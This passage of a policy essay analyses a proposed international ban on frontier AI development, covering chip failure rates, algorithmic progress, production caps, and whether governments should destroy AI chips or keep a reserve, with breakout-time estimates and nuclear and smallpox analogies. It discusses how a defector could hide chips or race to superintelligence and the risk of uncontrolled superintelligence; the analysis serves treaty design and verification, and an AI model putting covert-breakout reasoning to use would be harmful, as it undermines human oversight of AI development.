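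Even at 9 percent, there would be twelve times as many chips left after thirty years as the 100,000 that Barnett gives as the upper figure for training a leading model. Breakdowns would slow a secret project but not stop it. At the fault rate in Meta's run, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would have two or three chip faults a day, and Meta kept its larger cluster working about 90 percent of the time despite such faults.

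### Chips that are switched off

Heat and electric current cause much of the wear in electronics, so chips that run slowly or stay off should last longer. Titan's coolest processors lasted longer, which supports this. But moisture can corrode the contacts of chips in storage, and switching chips on and off every day could do more harm than leaving them running, because repeated heating and cooling cracks solder joints.

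Published failure rates come from machines in use, so any failure rate for chips in storage is a guess. If 1 percent of the remaining chips failed each year, 74 percent would still work after thirty years, or about 15 million of the 20 million.

Switching chips off would preserve them, which would be useful for a restart after a short halt but would keep them dangerous for longer under a permanent ban. A government that expected to leave the agreement could store its best chips and use up the others. Inspectors would have to keep visiting stored chips for longer than the original hardware in a busy data center.

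### Wear against better algorithms

Better algorithms have the same effect as a larger stock, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, because each chip can then accomplish more. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, what the surviving chips can do changes by this factor:

yearly change = (1 − yearly loss) × g

At a 9 percent annual loss, wear fully offsets efficiency gains only if g is at most 1 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.10, which is an improvement of about 10 percent a year. At a 5 percent loss, the limit is about 5 percent.

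Central estimates of past progress are much higher. The threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives that study's result as a halving of required computation every 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

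Newer estimates are often higher and less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about tenfold by comparing individual models, but calls the method quite unreliable. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, covers how quickly developers match abilities a larger model already has.

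At the other extreme, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that progress may have been only 20-fold over a decade for very small training runs. That is about 1.35-fold a year, which would still more than offset wear. The next table shows how the abilities of the surviving stock would change at a 9 percent yearly loss.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | After 5 years | After 10 years |
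|---|---|---|
| 1.10-fold (break-even) | no change | no change |
| 1.12-fold (a tenth of the threefold pace) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.35-fold (very small training runs) | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 3-fold (historical estimate) | 150 times | 23,000 times |

The last row assumes that research continues freely for ten years. It may overstate the danger, because much of the measured progress depended on larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer replacing an older design called the LSTM. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as training runs grow, so a ban that capped the size of training runs would limit further gains of this kind.

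Epoch AI's article argues that better data also explains much of the progress, and a ban would do less to slow improvements in data. In a technique called distillation, developers train a small model on a larger one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of the training computation. Developers could keep using existing models as teachers without training new large ones.

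### Why the drafts restrict research

Limits on training cannot stop researchers from finding better algorithms, because useful experiments can be tiny. Epoch AI describes a comparison in which a transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. One H100 can perform 3 × 10^16 FLOP in half a minute, and MIRI's draft would let anyone use over 300,000 times that amount without permission.

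Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across distant sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would classify each restricted project as either Banned or Controlled, meaning that governments would monitor it. Nobody could fund, teach or publish Banned research. Work on narrow AI would remain unrestricted.

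Scher and colleagues also worry about alternatives to deep learning, the method behind today's models, because a successful one might need far less hardware. Barnett thinks any restraint that lasts more than a few months will probably require some research restrictions, and classes continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. Governments can't withdraw a published algorithm, though they might eventually find a hidden data center.

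For chip wear to keep the danger from rising, the restrictions would have to slow progress to about a twelfth of its historical threefold pace at a 9 percent loss, or about a twentieth at a 5 percent loss. They seem unlikely to hold progress that low for decades, particularly if AI systems can do some of the research, so governments should expect to tighten the hardware limits as well.

### How the limits would have to fall

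If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to the computing power of a single RTX 5090 gaming card in less than four years. Barnett warns that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

If restrictions slowed progress to a tenth of that pace, the limit would still be about 5 H100-equivalents after ten years and would not fall to the level of a gaming card for 33 to 39 years, depending on how officials rate the card's speed. If 1,000 H100s would be safe at the start, governments would have almost forty more years. A ten-year halt could therefore leave most consumer hardware unregulated, but a permanent ban would eventually have to cover it unless algorithmic progress nearly stopped.

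Officials would need evidence of how fast the danger was growing. The draft would have the technical body gather some by testing models trained between the two thresholds. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP in 2035 could do what once took 10^24, officials would know the limits were out of date.

But either leading power could veto a lasting reduction that affected its own companies or universities. A long agreement would work better if its limits fell automatically by a fixed percentage each year unless the council voted to stop the decrease. The council could still make larger cuts after a breakthrough.

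### Capping production at replacement

MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council limit annual chip production to the amount needed to replace aging chips and to allow "modest expansion" for approved uses. If 9 percent of the chips failed each year, replacing failures in the projected end-of-2026 stock of 53 million H100-equivalents would take about 4.8 million a year, a seventh of projected 2026 sales.

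If a ban lets owners replace old chips, the cap on replacements should count computing capacity. The 20.7 million chips sold by late 2025 have roughly the capacity of 20 million H100s. If owners could replace each one with a B200, the number of chips would stay the same but capacity would eventually rise to about 47 million H100-equivalents. A cap on spending would be even looser. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, and at that rate the same money buys seven times as much capacity after five years.

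The number of new chips allowed each year should also depend on actual losses. Suppose governments allow 4.8 million H100-equivalents a year because they expect 9 percent of the stock to fail, but only 5 percent does. The stock would then grow toward 95 million. A safer rule would let an owner buy new capacity only after inspectors certified the destruction of the same amount of old capacity. Owners would then have a reason to surrender broken chips instead of selling them to a repair shop.

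Even small exceptions add up over decades. An expansion of 3 percent a year would double the stock in about 23 years.

Idle factories are another problem. If manufacturers kept enough equipment to make 33 million H100-equivalents a year, they could produce another 53 million in about 19 months after a government abandoned the cap. MIRI's draft is therefore stricter about factory equipment than about chips. Chip sales between members have a presumption of approval, but equipment sales need the Executive Council's consensus. Governments could reduce the danger further by closing production lines that aren't needed to make replacement chips.

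### Ending production

Scher and colleagues also discuss banning all new AI chips if governments cannot monitor factories or prevent smuggling. The notes to the forerunner treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website describe the same alternative. Such a ban would leave no new chips for smugglers to divert, but people would lose the benefits of those chips. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that they had closed or were making only other products, such as phone chips.

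The loss would be small at first, because a ban on large training runs would free some hardware. If the five large American developers all used half their capacity for research and training, as OpenAI did in 2025, the ban would free about 3 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents. That would be enough to replace the chips that fail in the first two to three years, at the rates in the table. Shortages would then grow, and black-market buyers would pay more for a working chip.

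Ending production seems reasonable for a halt of up to ten years, because around 40 to 60 percent of the chips would probably survive, enough to keep many services running. Governments that planned to restart production could also keep some factory equipment under seal, but they would have to accept the risk that its owners could use it to restart early.

### What a permanent ban would have to decide

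Under a permanent ban, governments would eventually have to decide whether to keep replacing chips. If they did, they would have to guard an industry capable of supplying a secret project for as long as the ban lasted. Without replacements, the permitted AI services would eventually end, although hidden chips from the existing stock might outlast many of them.

Governments would also have to decide what to do about ordinary computers. *From AGI to ASI* reports that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, computing power that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $66,000 in 2030 and less than $9,000 in 2035. Article VIII restricts research on AI chips, but some improvements in manufacturing also help phones and laptops, and MIRI's draft does not limit sales of these devices between members. A short halt can work despite such progress. Under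 a permanent ban, governments would have to slow it, inspect more and more ordinary machines, or accept that more people could train powerful models at home.

The research restrictions would also become harder to define. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, so officials could try to track them during a halt. Under a permanent ban, those people would retire, and governments would have to decide what universities could teach their successors. Inspectors would need to understand forbidden methods well enough to recognize them, so someone would have to keep teaching the subject.

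## Whether to destroy the stock or keep it as a hedge

Many chips would last for decades, so governments that wanted them gone sooner would have to destroy them. Doing so would prevent anyone from restarting AI development quickly, but it would also leave the governments enforcing the ban without chips. They could keep some as a hedge in case another state broke the ban.

### The case for destruction

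The argument for destruction assumes that building a superintelligence will continue to take many AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan depends on this too. They see early signs that this is changing in models that improve by doing more computation for each answer. If someone found a method that worked on ordinary computers, destroying AI chips would achieve little.

The argument also depends on a government being able to use surviving chips for forbidden work before others stopped it. Inspections don't remove this danger. Scher and colleagues write that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones, and they rely on export controls and enforcement for those. A government that still has chips and is willing to break the ban openly can expel the inspectors and start training the same day.

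Destruction also helps only if chips are slow to replace. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that copying the chip supply chain would probably take over a decade, even for a technologically advanced country. The work would be hard to hide. A machine for printing the most advanced circuits is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

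A large budget would not solve the problem quickly. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* puts the Manhattan Project's peak annual cost at 0.4 percent of American GDP, a share equal to about $122 billion today. At the performance per dollar that Epoch AI gives for the H100, that would buy about 2.7 million H100s a year, but only if that many were for sale.

The ten-year estimate is an informed guess, and it applies only if governments dismantle the factories as well as the chips. It is probably too long for China, which already makes some AI chips and would still have the engineers who know how to make them.

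Finally, the extra warning time would help only if other governments were willing to act on it. Ten years is enough for negotiation and sanctions to work, while a week leaves little besides sabotage and military force.

### Why MIRI would keep the chips

Scher and colleagues agree that destroying the chips would lengthen breakout time, but they think monitoring is feasible and don't want to lose the services that run on the chips. Access to chips also gives countries a reason to join the coalition. MIRI proposes letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, which would be impossible if it had none.

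Monitoring also looks cheap. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the AI Futures Project's Plan A proposal, report that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

The equipment is cheap, but it may not be reliable, because engineers have yet to build and test most of it at scale. MIRI's preference for keeping the chips is reasonable if verification improves quickly and governments are willing to enforce the rules. If either condition fails, the case for destroying them becomes much stronger.

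### How much time destruction would buy

A simple formula compares the two options:

breakout time = time to obtain chips + required FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip)

Suppose a government seizes one million H100-equivalents, about half of the chips in China or 7 percent of those in the United States. It already has the chips, so the first term is zero. If a superintelligence took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as training Grok 4, the second term would be:

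5 × 10^26 ÷ (1,000,000 × 10^15) = 500,000 seconds, or about six days

If governments had destroyed the chips and the factories, the first term alone would be about ten years.

Six days is unrealistically short because a developer has to run many experiments before the final training run, some of which fail. If the experiments took ten times as much computation as the final run, the total would be 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the million chips would need about two months. Writing software and preparing data would add time that extra chips could not fully eliminate.

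The table adds a defector who hid 10,000 H100-equivalents before the destruction. The last column assumes that a rebuilt industry supplies 100,000 H100-equivalents after ten years.

| Computation required | One million seized chips | 10,000 hidden chips | Rebuilt industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (one run the size of Grok 4's) | 6 days | 1.6 years | 10 years |
| 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP (the same run with experiments) | 2 months | 17 years | 12 years |
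| 10^29 FLOP | 3 years | over 300 years | 42 years |

In the first row, if inspectors have missed 10,000 chips, destroying the declared stock extends the breakout time from six days to 1.6 years. That is a large gain, though much less than a decade. If the requirement were only 10^24 FLOP, a thousand hidden chips could meet it in 12 days, and destroying the declared stock would hardly matter.

In the last row, even a million seized chips would take three years, so other governments would have time to respond even if no chips had been destroyed. Destruction therefore helps most when the requirement is too high for hidden chips to meet but low enough for the declared stock to meet quickly. Nobody knows whether the true requirement is in that range, and better algorithms would lower it over time.

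### If the agreement collapses

A large stock could also make the end of an agreement more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this argument against Plan A, under which companies keep adding chips while governments hold back software progress. Forethought calculates that the world's computing capacity would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

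Forethought also cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that a tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would originally have taken a year would take about two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and a day or less if it failed in 2040.

If the same relationship holds for smaller stocks, destroying 99 percent of the chips would stretch a one-year intelligence explosion to 25 years. This extrapolation is very rough because nobody has observed one at any scale.

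Forethought points out that the extra speed matters little to someone who already thinks an intelligence explosion would be 99 percent likely to cause human extinction. It matters much more to someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and expects a shortage of computing power to keep progress slow.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, defends the larger stock, provided governments prepare in advance to destroy it if the deal breaks down. It also ranks a breakdown as a bigger risk than covert projects. That ranking is a reason to consider destroying chips early, because inspectors who can expose a covert project still cannot keep the deal from breaking down.

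Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep working.

Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops both sides from attacking, but here the same fear could stop China from responding to an American violation. If China destroyed American data centers, it would lose its own in return. The United States might also have copied its new model elsewhere by then, so China would give up its chips without regaining the lead. If governments destroyed the chips at the start, they would act while they still agreed and avoid having to make this decision in a crisis.

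### What a reserve could do

Destroying the chips would also weaken security. If every declared chip were destroyed, anyone who had hidden 10,000 would have the most powerful AI hardware in the world. People could also still run openly published models on small clusters to attack computer networks, and defenders would want chips of their own to find and fix software vulnerabilities first.

Scher and colleagues are skeptical of relying on defensive technology. They think it may eventually be possible to protect all critical computer systems, but expect a period when AI can attack systems that nobody has yet secured. They also doubt that defenses could keep up with everything a superintelligence might invent. This is a good argument against replacing a ban with better defenses, but a country with a ban still needs to protect its hospitals and power grids.

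Chips could also help enforce the ban. Inspectors could use AI to search satellite images, shipping records and payments for signs of a hidden project. The proposed systems for checking data centers also need their own trusted computers.

Defense and detection don't take millions of chips. At ten AI workers per H100, the rate assumed earlier for AI researchers, 10,000 H100s could run 100,000 workers. This work therefore justifies keeping a small reserve to run approved models, but not enough hardware to train a new leading model.

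Bargaining is a better argument for keeping a large stock, at least for a while. A government that destroys its chips before negotiations end has nothing left to trade. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new intermediate-range missiles in Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks on limiting them, and the two sides later gave up such missiles under the 1987 INF Treaty. This argument no longer applies once the other side has agreed to matching cuts and begun making them.

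### Whether racing a defector is a hedge

The most ambitious use of a reserve would be to build a superintelligence first if a defector were about to succeed. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

If any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, using the stock to race a defector would only add a second project with the same result, perhaps sooner. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* calls superintelligence a "global suicide button" and argues that governments that understood this would be much less likely to run secret projects. On this view, the only useful response is to stop the defector, if necessary by sabotage or force, neither of which requires a stock of AI chips.

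Racing could make sense if alignment is difficult but solvable, because a careful government might then build a safe system before a reckless government built a dangerous one. It could also use the chip reserve for alignment research, with AI doing much of the work. Scher and colleagues doubt this would succeed, because early systems might be unable to solve the problem, and those capable of solving it might already be unsafe. A race would also leave the careful government very little time to take precautions.

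A model by Gan gives one way to think about the choice between these views. Each country decides whether to restart development after it catches the other cheating. Restarting pays if:

chance of surviving a race × value of the power regained > extra cost of development + extra risk to everything else of value

In Gan's example, a race between both countries has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a project by one country alone has a 20 percent chance. The left side is then 1.2 and the right side 0.8, so restarting is the better choice. With Gan's other inputs unchanged, that stops being true once the risk of a two-sided race exceeds about 53 percent. If a second project adds no risk of its own, the limit is 70 percent. Gan chose the values for illustration, so the exact percentages mean little. But leaders' threat to race becomes less credible the more dangerous they believe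 superintelligence is.

Even a credible threat may give little protection. Gan calculates that a 32 percent chance of catching a violation in time would be enough to make cheating unprofitable in the example, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

The reserve would also have to be ready in time. A secret project with 100,000 H100s would need about 58 days for a training run the size of Grok 4's. If other governments discovered it halfway through, they would have 29 days left. A million chips already running could finish the same training in six days if the code and data were ready. Reinstalling chips stored apart from their servers could take up to three months. Only a reserve kept ready to train immediately could finish first, and rivals would have the most reason to fear that kind.

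Keeping a reserve could also make the agreement more likely to fail. MIRI warns that states with their own hardware may abandon the agreement and join the race if they aren't sure that others can stop a defector. This risk seems serious enough that governments should not keep chips for use in a race, even if they think alignment is solvable.

### Unequal holdings

The United States has about seven times as many H100-equivalents as China, so the two countries would disagree about what cut is fair. Equal percentage cuts would preserve the American lead, and an equal ceiling would remove it.

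| Rule | United States | China | Time for each to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 14 million | 2 million | 10 hours; 3 days |
| Each destroys 90% | 1.4 million | 200,000 | 4 days; 29 days |
| Each destroys 99% | 140,000 | 20,000 | 41 days; 9.5 months |
| Each keeps 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 29 days for both |

Under the equal ceiling, the United States would destroy almost 99 percent of its chips and China 90 percent. American officials would have trouble defending that at home. China could object just as strongly to a percentage cut that locked in a sevenfold disadvantage.

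The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Given that precedent, China is unlikely to accept the more unequal ratio of 7 to 1 for long.

If both countries had equal computing power, the follower could catch up with a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, according to Gan's model, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leading country might therefore want better inspections in return for equal holdings.

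Deeper cuts also require more accurate counts, because hidden chips give a larger advantage under a low ceiling. If the United States hid 100,000 H100-equivalents today, they would add less than 1 percent to its 14 million. Under a ceiling of 200,000, the same hidden chips would give it 50 percent more than China.

The size of each side's reserve also affects whether it would enforce the agreement. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing capacity and China has 20 percent. Countries also hold chips in "cold storage", which the threat of mutual destruction doesn't cover. Those chips are divided as they were before the deal, with 80 percent American and 8 percent Chinese. Forethought observes that if both sides destroyed their working data centers, China's capacity would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. That would give China a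 strong reason not to carry out its threat.

An equal reserve would remove that reason. A compromise could start with equal percentage cuts and move over several years toward the same low limit for both countries, with each cut depending on successful inspections. The United States would keep its lead while trust was lowest, and China would have a set date for the gap to close.

### How rivals would see a reserve

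Nuclear strategists have debated a similar question for decades. In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell proposed that states destroy their nuclear weapons but keep nuclear latency, the ability to build such weapons, so that they could rearm within weeks. A state that cheated would soon face rearmed opponents and so gain little.

In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of deterrence, warned that a world where countries had given up nuclear weapons but could rebuild them would be "a nervous world." Schelling expected a dozen or so countries to keep plans for rapid rearmament and targets for a first strike. In any crisis, each would be tempted to rebuild first and attack before the others were ready.

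Later research supports parts of both arguments. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Influence without Arms* (2024) finds that nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb, can deter opponents and increase a country's influence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) finds that countries using latency as a bargaining tool needed enough capability to make the threat believable, but that too much made their promises of restraint hard to believe. A government that kept millions of chips ready for training would also have trouble convincing others of its restraint.

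A stock kept for a peaceful purpose can still make other countries suspicious. Japan owns about 44 tonnes of plutonium separated from used reactor fuel, which it says it will use to generate electricity. Most of it is stored in Britain and France, and international inspectors monitor it. These measures reduce the danger, but Chinese officials have still repeatedly questioned why Japan needs so much.

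The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a closer parallel to storing chips. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It put the surplus into monitored storage instead of destroying it, and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran later reused some of the stored machines and installed better ones, and within a few years the estimate fell to weeks.

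The nuclear analogy fails in one important respect, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger its owner as much as its owner's rivals. A rebuilt nuclear arsenal can deter an opponent without anyone using it, so two rivals can each have one and survive. Schell's argument therefore gives little support to keeping chips in reserve for a race, but Schelling's warning about crises still applies.

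### The smallpox stocks

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Since the mid-1980s, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have had official permission to keep the live virus. Governments have argued ever since about whether to destroy it.

In 1993 *Science* published both sides of the debate over the smallpox stocks. In *The Remaining Stocks of Smallpox Virus Should Be Destroyed*, Brian Mahy and colleagues argued that an escape could be disastrous and that scientists could do much of the remaining research with the virus's genetic sequence and harmless fragments of its DNA. Wolfgang Joklik and colleagues replied in *Why the Smallpox Virus Stocks Should Not Be Destroyed* that scientists still needed live virus to understand the disease. They added that destroying the official stocks would not guarantee that the virus was gone, because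 other stocks might exist elsewhere.

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the best reason to keep the smallpox virus was to develop antiviral drugs. The World Health Assembly had set a deadline of June 1999 for destroying the stocks, but postponed it that year and has never enforced a new one.

Later events gave both sides new evidence. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room in Maryland, and some of the virus was still alive. A Canadian team then built the related horsepox virus from DNA it had ordered by mail and published its method in 2018, which suggested that a skilled group could recreate smallpox too. Destroying the official stocks would therefore not remove every sample or prevent someone from making more.

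Chips are a better target for destruction than a virus because missed chips don't multiply, while a laboratory can grow a large amount of virus from one missed vial. Advanced chips are also harder to recreate, since that takes an industry rather than the small team that could recreate a virus.

The case for a reserve is also weaker for chips than for smallpox. Researchers keep the smallpox virus to develop drugs and vaccines, which protect people no matter who releases the disease. Keeping chips for cyber defense is similar, but keeping them to race toward superintelligence is more like planning to answer a smallpox attack by releasing more smallpox. The comparison therefore supports keeping a small amount of hardware for specific defensive work, and anyone who wants to keep more should have to justify it.

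### If the ban is permanent

Destroying the chips during a short halt would waste hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars that governments could use when development resumes. A permanent ban would remove that reason to keep them. Governments would also have no reason to keep chips for racing anyone who broke the ban if they adopted it because they believe nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence. They would still have reasons to keep some for permitted services, cyber defense and detection, but these uses would have to justify the risk of keeping the chips for as long as the ban lasted.

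A permanent reserve would need replacement chips, and the factory that made them would preserve the skills and equipment that destroying the stock was supposed to remove. Under a permanent ban, it would therefore be better to keep either no reserve or one small enough for a single, closely watched production line to maintain.

### A small joint reserve

Governments don't have to choose between keeping every chip and destroying them all. They could destroy most of the stock and keep a reserve small enough that seizing it would not allow a quick breakout. The formula for breakout time gives the largest safe size:

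largest reserve = required FLOP ÷ (speed per chip × response time needed)

If training a superintelligence takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP and governments want a year to respond, the reserve can hold at most about 16,000 H100-equivalents. Counting the compute needed for experiments would raise the limit to about 170,000, but a defector might have done the experiments beforehand. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate of threefold a year, the 16,000 limit would have to fall to about 5,000 after one year and below 100 after five.

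Joint control would make the reserve less threatening. The United States and China could put it in a third country, with inspectors from both present at all times. Either government could switch the chips off, but both would have to agree to switch them on or change which models are approved to run on them. The chips would run defensive and verification work for all members.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's uranium bank in Kazakhstan is a partial precedent for a shared computing reserve. The agency owns up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there, which members can buy if their normal supply of reactor fuel fails. This gives them less reason to build their own enrichment plants. A shared computing reserve could similarly give countries less reason to keep their own, though either power might fear that the other would veto access during an emergency.

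Governments that aren't ready to destroy their chips could seal most of them for a fixed period, perhaps three years, and then destroy them unless both sides voted to keep them. Without this default, governments could postpone the decision for decades, as they have with the smallpox stocks. A country could still refuse to comply when the date came, but it would have to break its commitment openly.

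Forethought's argument about which mistakes are easier to correct also supports starting with a small reserve. Its alternative to Plan A is to stop adding hardware and allow slow progress in software, because governments could bring more chips online later but would find it very hard to give up valuable data centers. The same reasoning applies to a halt, since governments can enlarge a reserve that proves too small for defensive work.

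All these schemes depend on controlling production. At the projected 2026 rate, manufacturers would make 16,000 H100-equivalents in little more than four hours.
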